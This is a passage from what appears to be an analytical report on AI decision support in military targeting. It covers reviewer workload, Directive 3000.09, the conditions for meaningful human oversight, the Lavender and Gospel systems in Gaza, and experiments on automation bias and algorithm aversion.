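A commander can add reviewers. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits than a single reviewer, though its delays also climb steeply near full capacity. Staff can also raise the vision model's threshold to get fewer proposals, but the model will then miss more launchers. The third option is for reviewers to work faster. At 5.9 proposals an hour, cutting the average review from 10 minutes to 8.7 reduces the delay from ten hours to one. Because each review is less than 80 seconds shorter and nobody has to order the change, this is the most tempting response and the hardest for an outsider to notice.

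Cutting the number of reviewers lengthens delays, just as adding proposals does. With five proposals an hour, reducing capacity from 6 reviews an hour to 5.1 also increases the delay from one hour to ten. Jones and Kinsella write that the Trump administration has sidelined and fired military lawyers who advise on targeting, and has almost totally dismantled the organisation built to prevent civilian casualties. If so, the US military was losing review capacity while its software was becoming able to produce more proposals.

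### The argument for speed

The case for using AI to speed up targeting has three premises:

1. The side that decides faster gains an advantage.
2. AI makes decisions faster.
3. The decisions remain as good as before.

American officers often explain the first premise with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide and act). The side that completes the loop first forces the other to respond to a situation that has already changed. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants limits on military AI, accepts that AI gives a military an advantage if it lets commanders complete the loop first. The Scud launchers of 1991 show why this speed matters. Klare adds that, in the view of US officials, Maven kept Iranian forces from rebuilding by quickly selecting targets again after each attack.

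Speed matters for targets that move or that could hurt someone soon. It matters much less for the roughly 9,000 targets in Iran that were not dynamic. Approving an attack on a missile factory in 25 minutes instead of two hours gains little if planners have known about the factory for years. Faster decisions also help little if a force runs out of munitions. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, praised the 13,000 strikes at a conference in September, then asked whether the department's supply chains could sustain such a pace for months or years.

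Shortening kill chains isn't good when the target is wrong, though Brigadier General John Cogbill of Central Command calls it "universally good" in Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*. Before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a longer chain might have given the person who had doubts time to raise them.

"Speed wins", a phrase in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, refers to how quickly the department adopts AI, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, though critics sometimes cite it as evidence that the department values speed over care in targeting. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke more directly about targeting on 30 April, when he told senators that AI's advantage applies to "targeting cycles", among other things.

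Good evidence supports the second premise if it refers to preparing decisions. Hvylya reports that one targeting cell can now go from detection to strike within minutes, which once took hours. An anonymous official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats these figures but does not explain how they were measured. The Air Force's DASH experiments also support the premise, despite the subtle errors in some of the plans.

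Fortune (2026) quotes Craig Jones, a co-author of the history of the kill chain, as saying that AI recommends targets "quicker in some ways than the speed of thought". Faster recommendations shorten the preparation for a decision, but making the decision still takes as long as an officer needs to think about each recommendation, unless the officer saves time by skipping that step.

The third premise has the least evidence behind it. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no data on errors. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Probasco's study, similarly argues that AI could shorten the Air Force's 72-hour cycle for planning daily missions while maintaining quality and human judgment, though it acknowledges new risks. This is a proposal, so it is not evidence that quality was maintained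 in practice.

Ordinary tests of AI models would not settle the question either. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that they reveal little about how a system and its users behave in a hierarchy, under stress and short of time. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, warns that faster cycles may leave less room for critical thought. It also cites earlier research in which time pressure and heavy workloads made people more likely to follow wrong advice from a machine. Manson's interviews suggest that something like this is already happening. She told GZERO Media that the work behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check it is eroding.

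Defenders of the software reply, with good reason, that staff can spend the time they save on checking. By Cukor's estimate, 97% of the work is gathering information and 3% is analysing it, or about 58 minutes and less than two minutes of each hour. If software cuts the gathering to a tenth, staff can analyse for five times as long as before and still finish in 15 minutes. Working faster need not mean working less carefully, and having a tired analyst copy coordinates between eight systems was not a useful safeguard.

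The reply shows that quality can be kept, but whether it is depends on what commanders ask for. General Erik Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps and later led Central Command, judged the development team by the efficiency of targeting, according to Probasco. That is a sensible way to get useful software, but a unit judged only by efficiency has a reason to use the time it saves to process more targets. Kahn and colleagues think the need for speed could lead officers to hand decisions to software even when they know it introduces errors, but doubt early reports that Israeli officers in Gaza had only seconds to approve strikes.

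The military could use its own records to test whether staff spend the time Maven saves on checking targets. Maven moves each target through stages, so a headquarters could log how long each reviewer had a target open and how many proposed targets each reviewer rejected. Staff were probably using the saved time to check if review times stayed the same or grew as the number of targets rose, and probably weren't if review times fell and rejections became rare. The department has announced how many targets its forces struck in Iran, but does not appear to have published review times or rejection counts.

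### Escalation when both sides speed up

The case for faster decisions depends on the enemy staying slow. If the enemy acquires similar software, the advantage shrinks, and both sides may have less time to check whether an alarm is real.

The time leaders have to decide is roughly the warning they receive minus the time their staff need to prepare a response. Suppose a state can see an enemy preparing missiles 60 minutes before launch, and its staff need 40 minutes to prepare a response. Its leaders have 20 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the staff work to 10 minutes, they have 50, so faster staff work can reduce the pressure on them. But if the enemy then uses AI to prepare its missiles faster, the warning may fall to 15 minutes. The leaders would then have five minutes, less than when both sides were slow, and a telephone call to the other government would still take as long as before.

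Mistakes are more dangerous in those five minutes. Tech Policy Press's *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* describes how a partly invented intelligence assessment could feed into a targeting recommendation that someone approves in seconds. The other side would see only the attack and might retaliate before anyone discovered the error. The article also mentions a US Navy test in which a rogue drone caused a tugboat to capsize. The accident is evidence that autonomous machines can do harm before people stop them, but it is weak evidence about escalation because no enemy was present to retaliate.

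The war with Iran doesn't tell us much about a war between two sides that both make decisions quickly. Caine said that US forces had established local air superiority less than three days into the war. Fast targeting also did not stop political leaders from making the largest decisions. President Trump approved the operation the afternoon before it began, and the two governments agreed to a ceasefire after 38 days.

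Escalation could still begin lower in the chain of command. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a radar because it guides anti-aircraft missiles, without knowing that it also warns of nuclear attack. The enemy's leaders may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. A slower process would give specialists outside the targeting cell more chance to object, though they might still miss the radar's second purpose. Keeping a list of such sites and referring any proposed strike on them to a senior commander would also help, but it would slow strikes on those few targets.

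Mutual acceleration may also take longer than the argument assumes. In *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that a state cannot simply download an AI targeting system. It also needs surveillance equipment, data pipelines and battle management software, which most armed forces lack. This is less reassuring about the largest powers. According to Kahn and colleagues, the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting in their command structures with AI decision support, which shortens the time from sensor to weapon.

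## What human control of a strike requires

The American and Israeli militaries both say that a person approves each attack. That person may spend an hour reviewing the evidence or may only click once on a row in a list. Some of the usual terms for human control apply to both cases.

### In the loop, on the loop and meaningful control

A human is *in the loop* if a person must approve the system's output before it takes effect, and *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The difference matters most when the person does nothing, perhaps because the link has failed or ten other alerts are on the screen. In that case, the weapon hits the lorry from the earlier example if the human is on the loop, but not if the human is in the loop.

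The same weapon can be used with an operator in the loop or on the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to attack, which puts the operator in the loop. An outsider would need both the unit's orders and the technical manual to know which term applies.

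Both terms describe a person's place in the process, not how well that person decides. An officer who accepts every proposal without reading it is still in the loop. Campaigners and diplomats in the debate on autonomous weapons therefore often call for *meaningful human control*, by which they roughly mean that the person understands the situation and can affect the result. Governments have not agreed on a definition, and according to Just Security, the phrase is as ambiguous as the American alternative.

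That alternative is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. A ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile, for example, cannot examine the target as closely as planners can examine an apartment block. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had kept the phrase for more than ten years without clarifying it. A flexible standard can cover very different weapons, but without a stated minimum nobody can show that a unit has exercised too little judgment. Allies' policies also differ in wording, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three versions among Australia's coalition partners.

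### Directive 3000.09

The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by what the operator still has to do once the weapon is active.

| Category | What the weapon does | What the operator does | Closest common term |
|---|---|---|---|
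| Semi-autonomous | Engages only the targets or specific groups an operator has selected | Selects the target | Human in the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets | Can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage | Human on the loop |
| Other autonomous | Selects and engages targets | Activates the weapon | Human out of the loop |

A specific group means something like one particular formation of tanks, not every tank of a certain model. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation.

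The directive allows autonomous weapons and does not require a human in the loop. Its main safeguard is a senior review, in which most such weapons need approval from three top officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and that the weapon will stop or prompt for instructions if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended.

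Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers, according to the entry for *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

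The human-judgment standard requires only that weapons be "designed to allow" people to exercise judgment, which does not ensure that an operator examines the evidence. Other provisions partly fill this gap. The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment, trained operators must be able to understand the displays easily, and whoever authorises an attack must take appropriate care. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision, no list of facts the operator must see, and no limit on how many targets one person may handle.

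On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published a new version.

Congress may define the standard itself. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill, not yet law, that would write the phrase into statute and spell out some of what it requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. An auditor could check compliance with each of these requirements, but not with the word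 "appropriate".

### Software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". By the usual definition Maven is not a weapon system, so a headquarters can adopt it without any of the directive's reviews. The directive does require rigorous testing of AI inside a weapon, but it largely leaves out AI used to prepare the decision before anyone launches a weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* therefore goes too far in reporting that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI.

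The boundary is not sharp, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions similar to Maven's, such as identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators and prioritising selected targets. If the department treated the platform and the missile as one weapon system, as General Donahue's description of Maven suggests, the rules on testing, training and displays would apply to the software too. The senior review still would not apply, because a person selects the target.

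CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that merges sensor data, assigns targets and commands munitions should count as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its reason is that the directive defines autonomy by the person's role in targeting, not by what the system is made of. The reasoning is sound, and this wider definition would matter if the agents in Agent Network ever ordered strikes by themselves. But it would do little about the software now in use, because it would still exclude a platform on which a person approves every strike, even if that person approved one every 20 seconds.

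Other rules also apply to Maven's users, including targeting doctrine, the rules of engagement and the law of war. The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These principles apply to AI in general, but do not themselves require three senior officials to approve targeting software before a headquarters uses it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

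A more exact test comes from civilian research. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, combined work from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to ask when a person overseeing an AI system actually reduces its risks. They had the European Union's AI Act in mind, which does not cover military systems, so applying their test to air strikes is an extension. They argue that the person needs all of the following:

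- *Power to change the outcome.* The person can do something that makes a real difference. A broken stop button, or an objection that everyone ignores by default, is only a "pseudo-option".
- *Access to the relevant facts.* The person knows enough to recognise the risk and to choose an action that would reduce it. Complete knowledge is unnecessary.
- *Self-control.* The person can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep paying attention. Speed alone does not. A worker who slams a stop button because a robot is about to injure a colleague has made a real decision.
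- *Fitting intentions.* The person wants to do the job properly. An officer who mainly wants a high strike count may meet the other conditions and still let a bad proposal through.

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and that someone who also meets the fourth is an effective overseer. An approver who lacks the facts is therefore both a poor safeguard and the wrong person to blame. All four conditions are matters of degree, and the degree required depends on the stakes. The paper doesn't specify that degree, so a headquarters can't use it to work out how many minutes to spend reviewing a strike.

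People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in which a drone crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. This result concerns overseers' feelings rather than how many errors they catch, but it suggests that an officer whose power of approval is merely formal may not feel answerable for the strike.

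### Four people in the targeting chain

The table applies the conditions to four people who might each count as the human in control.

| Person | Power | Facts | Self-control | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst with time and sources | Only if a refusal stops the proposal | Good | Good if rested | Good if superiors reward accuracy |
| Approver who sees only a score | Full | Almost none | Of little use without facts | Of little use without facts |
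| Supervisor who can abort | Only before impact, and only while the link works | Depends on the display | Hard to keep up on a quiet watch | Weaker if superiors treat an abort as a failure |
| Commander who approves a whole list | Full | Good on rules and totals, poor on single targets | Good if there is time | Depends on the objectives |

The analyst is in the best position to notice that the long covered load is a bundle of pipes. Given an hour, the analyst can open the original video, ask for a second drone, and find out that both reports of a launcher came from the same informant. But if a targeting officer can move the card to the next stage despite the analyst's objection, the analyst cannot stop the strike, even though they know the most about the lorry.

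The approver who sees only a score, by contrast, can stop the strike but has nothing on the screen that gives a reason to refuse. In the earlier example, one model's flags were right 95% of the time at a missile base and 15% of the time on public roads. The approver cannot tell from a score of 0.7 which of these rates applies. They can only accept high scores and reject low ones, which the software could do with a threshold, so requiring their signature adds delay without adding information to the decision.

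A supervisor on the loop can stop a strike only if the abort command reaches the weapon before impact, and cannot stop it at all if the link is jammed. Suppose a weapon displays its chosen target ten seconds before impact. The picture takes one second to arrive, the supervisor needs five seconds to recognise the object and two to decide, and the abort command takes another second to reach the weapon. The total is nine seconds, which is just enough. If two weapons display targets at the same moment and the supervisor deals with them in turn, the second abort command arrives after 16 seconds, six seconds too late.

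This kind of supervision makes most sense for defence against missiles, which carry no people and could sink a ship while its crew waits for approval. The directive exempts defensive weapons used this way from the senior review. The same reasoning does not apply to a lorry outside a town, which may be carrying a family and poses no immediate threat.

In deliberate targeting, a commander normally approves a whole list of targets. If a two-hour meeting covers 200 targets, each gets 36 seconds. The commander cannot check them one by one, but can control the list in other ways, such as by setting the standard of evidence, removing a whole category of targets or asking how often earlier lists were wrong. If each target independently has a 5% chance of being a mistake, the list will contain about ten mistakes on average, and the chance of it containing none is less than one in 25,000. The error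 rate does not show which targets are mistakes, but a commander who has never asked for it does not know how many mistakes to expect when accepting the list.

In a headquarters, the conditions for effective oversight are often split between an analyst who has the facts and a commander who has the power. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility if each meets the conditions, but for simplicity their definition leaves out responsibility that belongs only to a group. Under a strict reading, such a headquarters would have no effective overseer. That seems too harsh, since a team can control a strike if the analyst's doubts reach the commander in time. The definition is still useful as a reason to check whether a doubt recorded at one stage is still visible at the next and whether anyone there has to answer it.

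### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The hardest real case is Israel's use of software to propose targets in Gaza after October 2023. Gospel proposes structures, while Lavender, a companion system, is essentially a database of people. According to Wood and colleagues, Lavender gives each person a risk score based on patterns of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of address. It then ranks people by how likely they are to be a threat and flags the highest scorers for possible lethal action.

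These features are indirect evidence. A militant may change address often to avoid detection, but the war forced most of Gaza's population to move, many of them several times. Unless the developers adjusted for this, address changes would have become less useful as evidence just as the military relied on them most.

Most public information about Lavender comes from journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence personnel. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the best known account in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the same account, the military approved wide use of the list after checking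 a sample of several hundred names by hand, and officers knew from that check that about one name in ten was wrong.

The Israeli military denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Wood and colleagues report that Israel has also played down Gospel, likening it to a glorified Excel sheet. But if officers approve names from a ranked spreadsheet without looking at the evidence, they have the same problem as with a more advanced program.

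If Abraham's account is accurate, the approvers resembled the officer who sees only a score. They could refuse, but checking the target's sex catches an error only when the wrongly marked person is a woman. It would not help a man whose phone had once belonged to a militant, or one who shared a militant's name. An error rate of one in ten would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were marked wrongly. The military did not strike everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths. It also leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on men correctly identified as members of an armed group.

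Approving names in 20 seconds would have been a choice, not fully explained by a lack of staff. With 20 reviewers on duty around the clock, the military could have spent 20 minutes on each of the 37,000 names and finished in about 26 days, though even 20 minutes may be too little for a decision to kill someone. This would take perhaps 100 people, which a military that can afford thousands of air strikes can also afford.

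Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of approvals within seconds and cite later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. They argue that the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. On this account, any fault lay less with hurried approvers than with the people who decided how certain the military had to be.

This would change who is responsible without making the strikes more careful. Suppose Lavender's scores match the true odds, which nobody outside the military can confirm. Of 1,000 people with a 90% chance of being militants, about 100 are not. If commanders also accept people at 70%, the next 1,000 names include about 300 who are not. One order to lower the threshold can put more wrong people on the list than any one approver could remove in a day. The commander who gives that order controls the threshold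 and, if someone has measured the error rate, has the facts needed to set it.

The two accounts could also both be partly true. Abraham's sources described a senior decision to accept the list after a sample check. Quick approvals by junior officers would naturally follow, because an officer whose superiors have already accepted a one-in-ten error rate has little reason to spend long checking each name.

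Checking a sample of a target list can show whether the software is good enough to use at all, but it cannot replace a check on each person whom the military intends to kill. Sampling is a sensible way to oversee many other systems. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as working out where the AI tended to fail and concentrating on borderline cases. In grading, students can still appeal errors that these approaches miss.

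Gospel's targets don't move, which should make them easier to review properly, but important facts about a building can still change within hours. An analyst may have correctly recorded a tunnel entrance under a block of flats in September, and three displaced families may have moved in the night before the strike is approved. The person who approves it needs to know about the families as much as the tunnel.

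### "A person approved it, so a person controlled it"

Officials often treat human approval as proof of human control. Written out in full, the argument needs more than that:

1. A person approved the strike.
2. A refusal would have stopped it.
3. The person knew enough to tell a sound proposal from an unsound one.
4. The person had the time and attention to use that knowledge, and wanted to use it.
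5. Therefore, that person controlled the strike.

A log of approvals shows only that a person approved each strike. Human control also requires that a refusal would have stopped it. This is usually true on paper, since doctrine requires an approval, but software can weaken it. In Klare's account, Maven produces new target lists within minutes. If a rejected target keeps reappearing and a tired officer has a 20% chance of accepting it each time, it has a 67% chance of being approved within five attempts. A refusal has lasting effect only if the system records it and the next reviewer can see the reason.

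The third premise fails when the approver sees only a score. It can also fail when the approver sees a full screen of information, if all of it comes from the same mistaken record. The fourth premise depends partly on workload and partly on people's tendency to go along with a machine's advice, which researchers have studied in experiments.

The number of refusals is weak evidence for the last two premises, because an officer can refuse many proposals without telling right ones from wrong ones. In the earlier example, the model flagged 585 vehicles, of which 90 were launchers. If an officer rejects half of them at random, still only 15% of the approved targets are launchers. If the officer instead rejects 90% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, the approved targets are 81 launchers and about 50 other vehicles, so 62% are launchers. The evidence of control is the difference between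 the share of wrong proposals that the officer rejects and the share of right ones. A headquarters could measure this in exercises by adding proposals that the organisers know to be wrong, such as a lorry of pipes with a high score, and counting how many the officer approves.

Defenders of the simple argument can reply that control means authority. The officer who signs must answer for the result, and knowing this makes them careful. Accountability does help, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it can also create the wrong incentive. If an officer must write a report after overruling the software but not after agreeing with it, agreeing becomes the safer choice for the officer. Requiring a short written reason for both would remove that incentive, but it would slow decisions somewhat. Whether the officer is also legally responsible is a separate question.

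Someone other than the approver may also control a strike. If a general sets the threshold, knows the error rate and could change either the threshold or the rules, then the general controls the strikes in an important sense. Investigators who interview only the officer who approved the strikes would miss the general's role.

### When people chose targets without AI

Defenders of AI targeting can point out that people often failed these conditions without it. Before the Belgrade embassy bombing, the person with doubts had relevant facts but no power. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion among the things that weaken self-control, and *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes an Army Ranger platoon that was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009.

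In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment. Having a human in the loop made the result worse, even though the crew had full power over the decision and access to the correct identification.

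These cases show that human judgment can also fail, so using AI does not necessarily make a decision worse. A fair comparison is between the whole process with AI and the whole process without it, each with its usual staff, workload and mistakes. Software can increase human control if it gives the approver better facts than a colleague's hurried summary would.

But the reply does not show that AI-assisted approvals meet the conditions. People once approved strikes with poor information, but that is a reason to improve the information, not to accept a screen that shows only a score. AI can also multiply errors. A tired analyst who misreads a video may get one target wrong, while a badly chosen threshold can put hundreds of wrong names on a list in an afternoon, and their scores will look normal to the reviewers.

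An analyst who spent a day assembling a target file by hand also learned along the way which report was old and which source had been wrong before. When software assembles the file in a minute, the approver receives the same documents without that knowledge. Sterz and colleagues describe one possible remedy, in which people form their own view of a case before they see the machine's answer. For the lorry, an analyst would watch the video and write down what the load appears to be before seeing the label and the score. This uses up some of the time the software saved, and people tend to like such systems less.

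## Over-reliance on machine advice and distrust of it

An analyst who sees the software's label before watching the video may accept it when it is wrong or dismiss it when it is right. Researchers call wrongly accepting a machine's advice automation bias. They call it algorithm aversion when people dismiss good advice because they prefer their own judgment, despite evidence that the machine would do better. An analyst who questions every flag from the launcher model on public roads is being sensible rather than averse, because only 15% of those flags were right.

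### Commission, omission and distrust

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, an analyst can see pipes sticking out from under a lorry's cover but passes the lorry on as a target because the model has labelled it "launcher" with a score of 0.9. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, nobody looks at a lorry carrying a real launcher because the model drew no box around it.

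Omissions can also harm civilians. If a clinic opened last month and nobody has entered it in the database, the map shows no blue outline around it. Staff who depend on the outlines may assume the building is unprotected. Critics have also alleged over-reliance on software in the Minab school strike.

Errors of omission are harder to catch because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look for what the software left out. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left when the software highlights one building. By then the workflow has determined which options the commander will consider.

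Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe two common explanations for over-reliance. People accept a ready-made answer to save the mental effort of deliberating. Sharing a decision with a machine also reduces their guilt if it goes wrong, which psychologists call moral buffering. Distrust arises because people tend to prefer what they have seen for themselves, and because they become warier of machines as the stakes rise.

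### Why better software can get less scrutiny

According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is probably because an analyst who finds a mistake every few flags keeps looking, while one who has checked 200 in a row without finding any comes to see checking as a waste of time.

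More accurate software can lead to more wrong approvals if reviewers become much less vigilant. If software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 80% are right, and alert reviewers catch 90% of the 200 errors, 20 errors get through. If a new version is right 95% of the time, but the reviewers have relaxed and catch only 20% of its 50 errors, 40 get through. The reviewers would have to catch 60% of the new version's errors to match the old result.

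If the new version were right 98% of the time, the same relaxed reviewers would let through only 16 errors, so a large enough gain in accuracy can make up for less careful review. But if the unit used the faster software to process five times as many proposals, 80 errors would get through. A commander therefore cannot predict the number of missed errors from the software's accuracy alone.

### The West Point experiment

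In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point. The cadets used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some of these features partly or fully hidden.

In most rounds, the cadets gave an answer, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

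To measure the two biases, they used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer by eye.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all these rounds, including those where the participant could not have made that error. The last row is the better guide to what happens when software makes a mistake, because it covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets followed the wrong advice about one time in 12, and civilians more than one time in six.

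Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups discounted right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but the rejection figures probably exaggerate distrust. If the advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, the cadets "rejected" it in nearly nine out of ten of those rounds. Yet they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly without help, so in most of the supposed rejections the cadet's first answer probably already matched the advice and there was nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

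The finding on wrong advice is stronger, though skill at the task complicates it. The civilians got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as poorly tested (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. The civilians barely distinguished between well and poorly tested advisers. It is reasonable to trust a tested system more, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a company's empty assurance might have swayed the cadets just as easily.

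The experiment is weak evidence of how people would behave in a wartime headquarters. The cadets were not yet serving officers, and AI tools became much more familiar in the three years between the two surveys. Participants were not exhausted, afraid or facing a growing backlog, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The design also could not test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it, since participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

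### Experiments with other groups

The civilians came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to study how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. People with the least knowledge, experience and familiarity had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% among people with a little more background, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI, who think they understand it but do not yet recognise its limits.

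This curve counts all changes of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the 16% among respondents with the most AI background could reflect better judgment or more stubbornness. That end of the curve is also less certain because few respondents had much background in AI. The rise near the low end matters more to the Pentagon, which doubled the number of Maven users in about eight months, because many of those users presumably know only a little about AI.

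Experiments closer to real targeting have mostly found distrust or no effect. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias.

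These results and the account of Israeli officers approving names from Lavender in about 20 seconds could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. Someone considering a few hypothetical strikes in a study has more time to hesitate than an officer working through a long list. A preference for human sources also doesn't show whether the approvals were correct. Shereshevsky warns that writers on military AI have repeated the claim of automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence, and stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

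In 2024 Dobos and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets play a gunner protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 video clips in which a stranger carried either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Correct labels did not significantly improve the cadets' decisions, nor did wrong ones significantly worsen them, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The cadets also knew that labels could be wrong and could see the stranger clearly enough to judge for themselves. An analyst looking at a 45-pixel square in a satellite image has much less visual information for checking a label.

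People seem to rely on machines more when they are unsure of what they see. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians, with advice from a robot, in a simulation designed to leave them uncertain. The participants trusted the robot too much. Giving it a physical body instead of showing it on a screen made no difference.

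Senior officers' trust in AI varies more with the system's features than either bias would suggest. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, asking them to rate their trust in hypothetical AI systems that varied in nine ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect, and average trust fell to 0.47 when deaths were highest.

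One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which is algorithm aversion if taken literally, though most of the ratings followed reasonable criteria. Lushenko measured officers' opinions of a system described on paper, however, and notes that the survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. If Lyell and Coiera are right, the officers' preference for precise systems also carries a risk, because their staff may be least likely to check the systems that officers trust most.

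### USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

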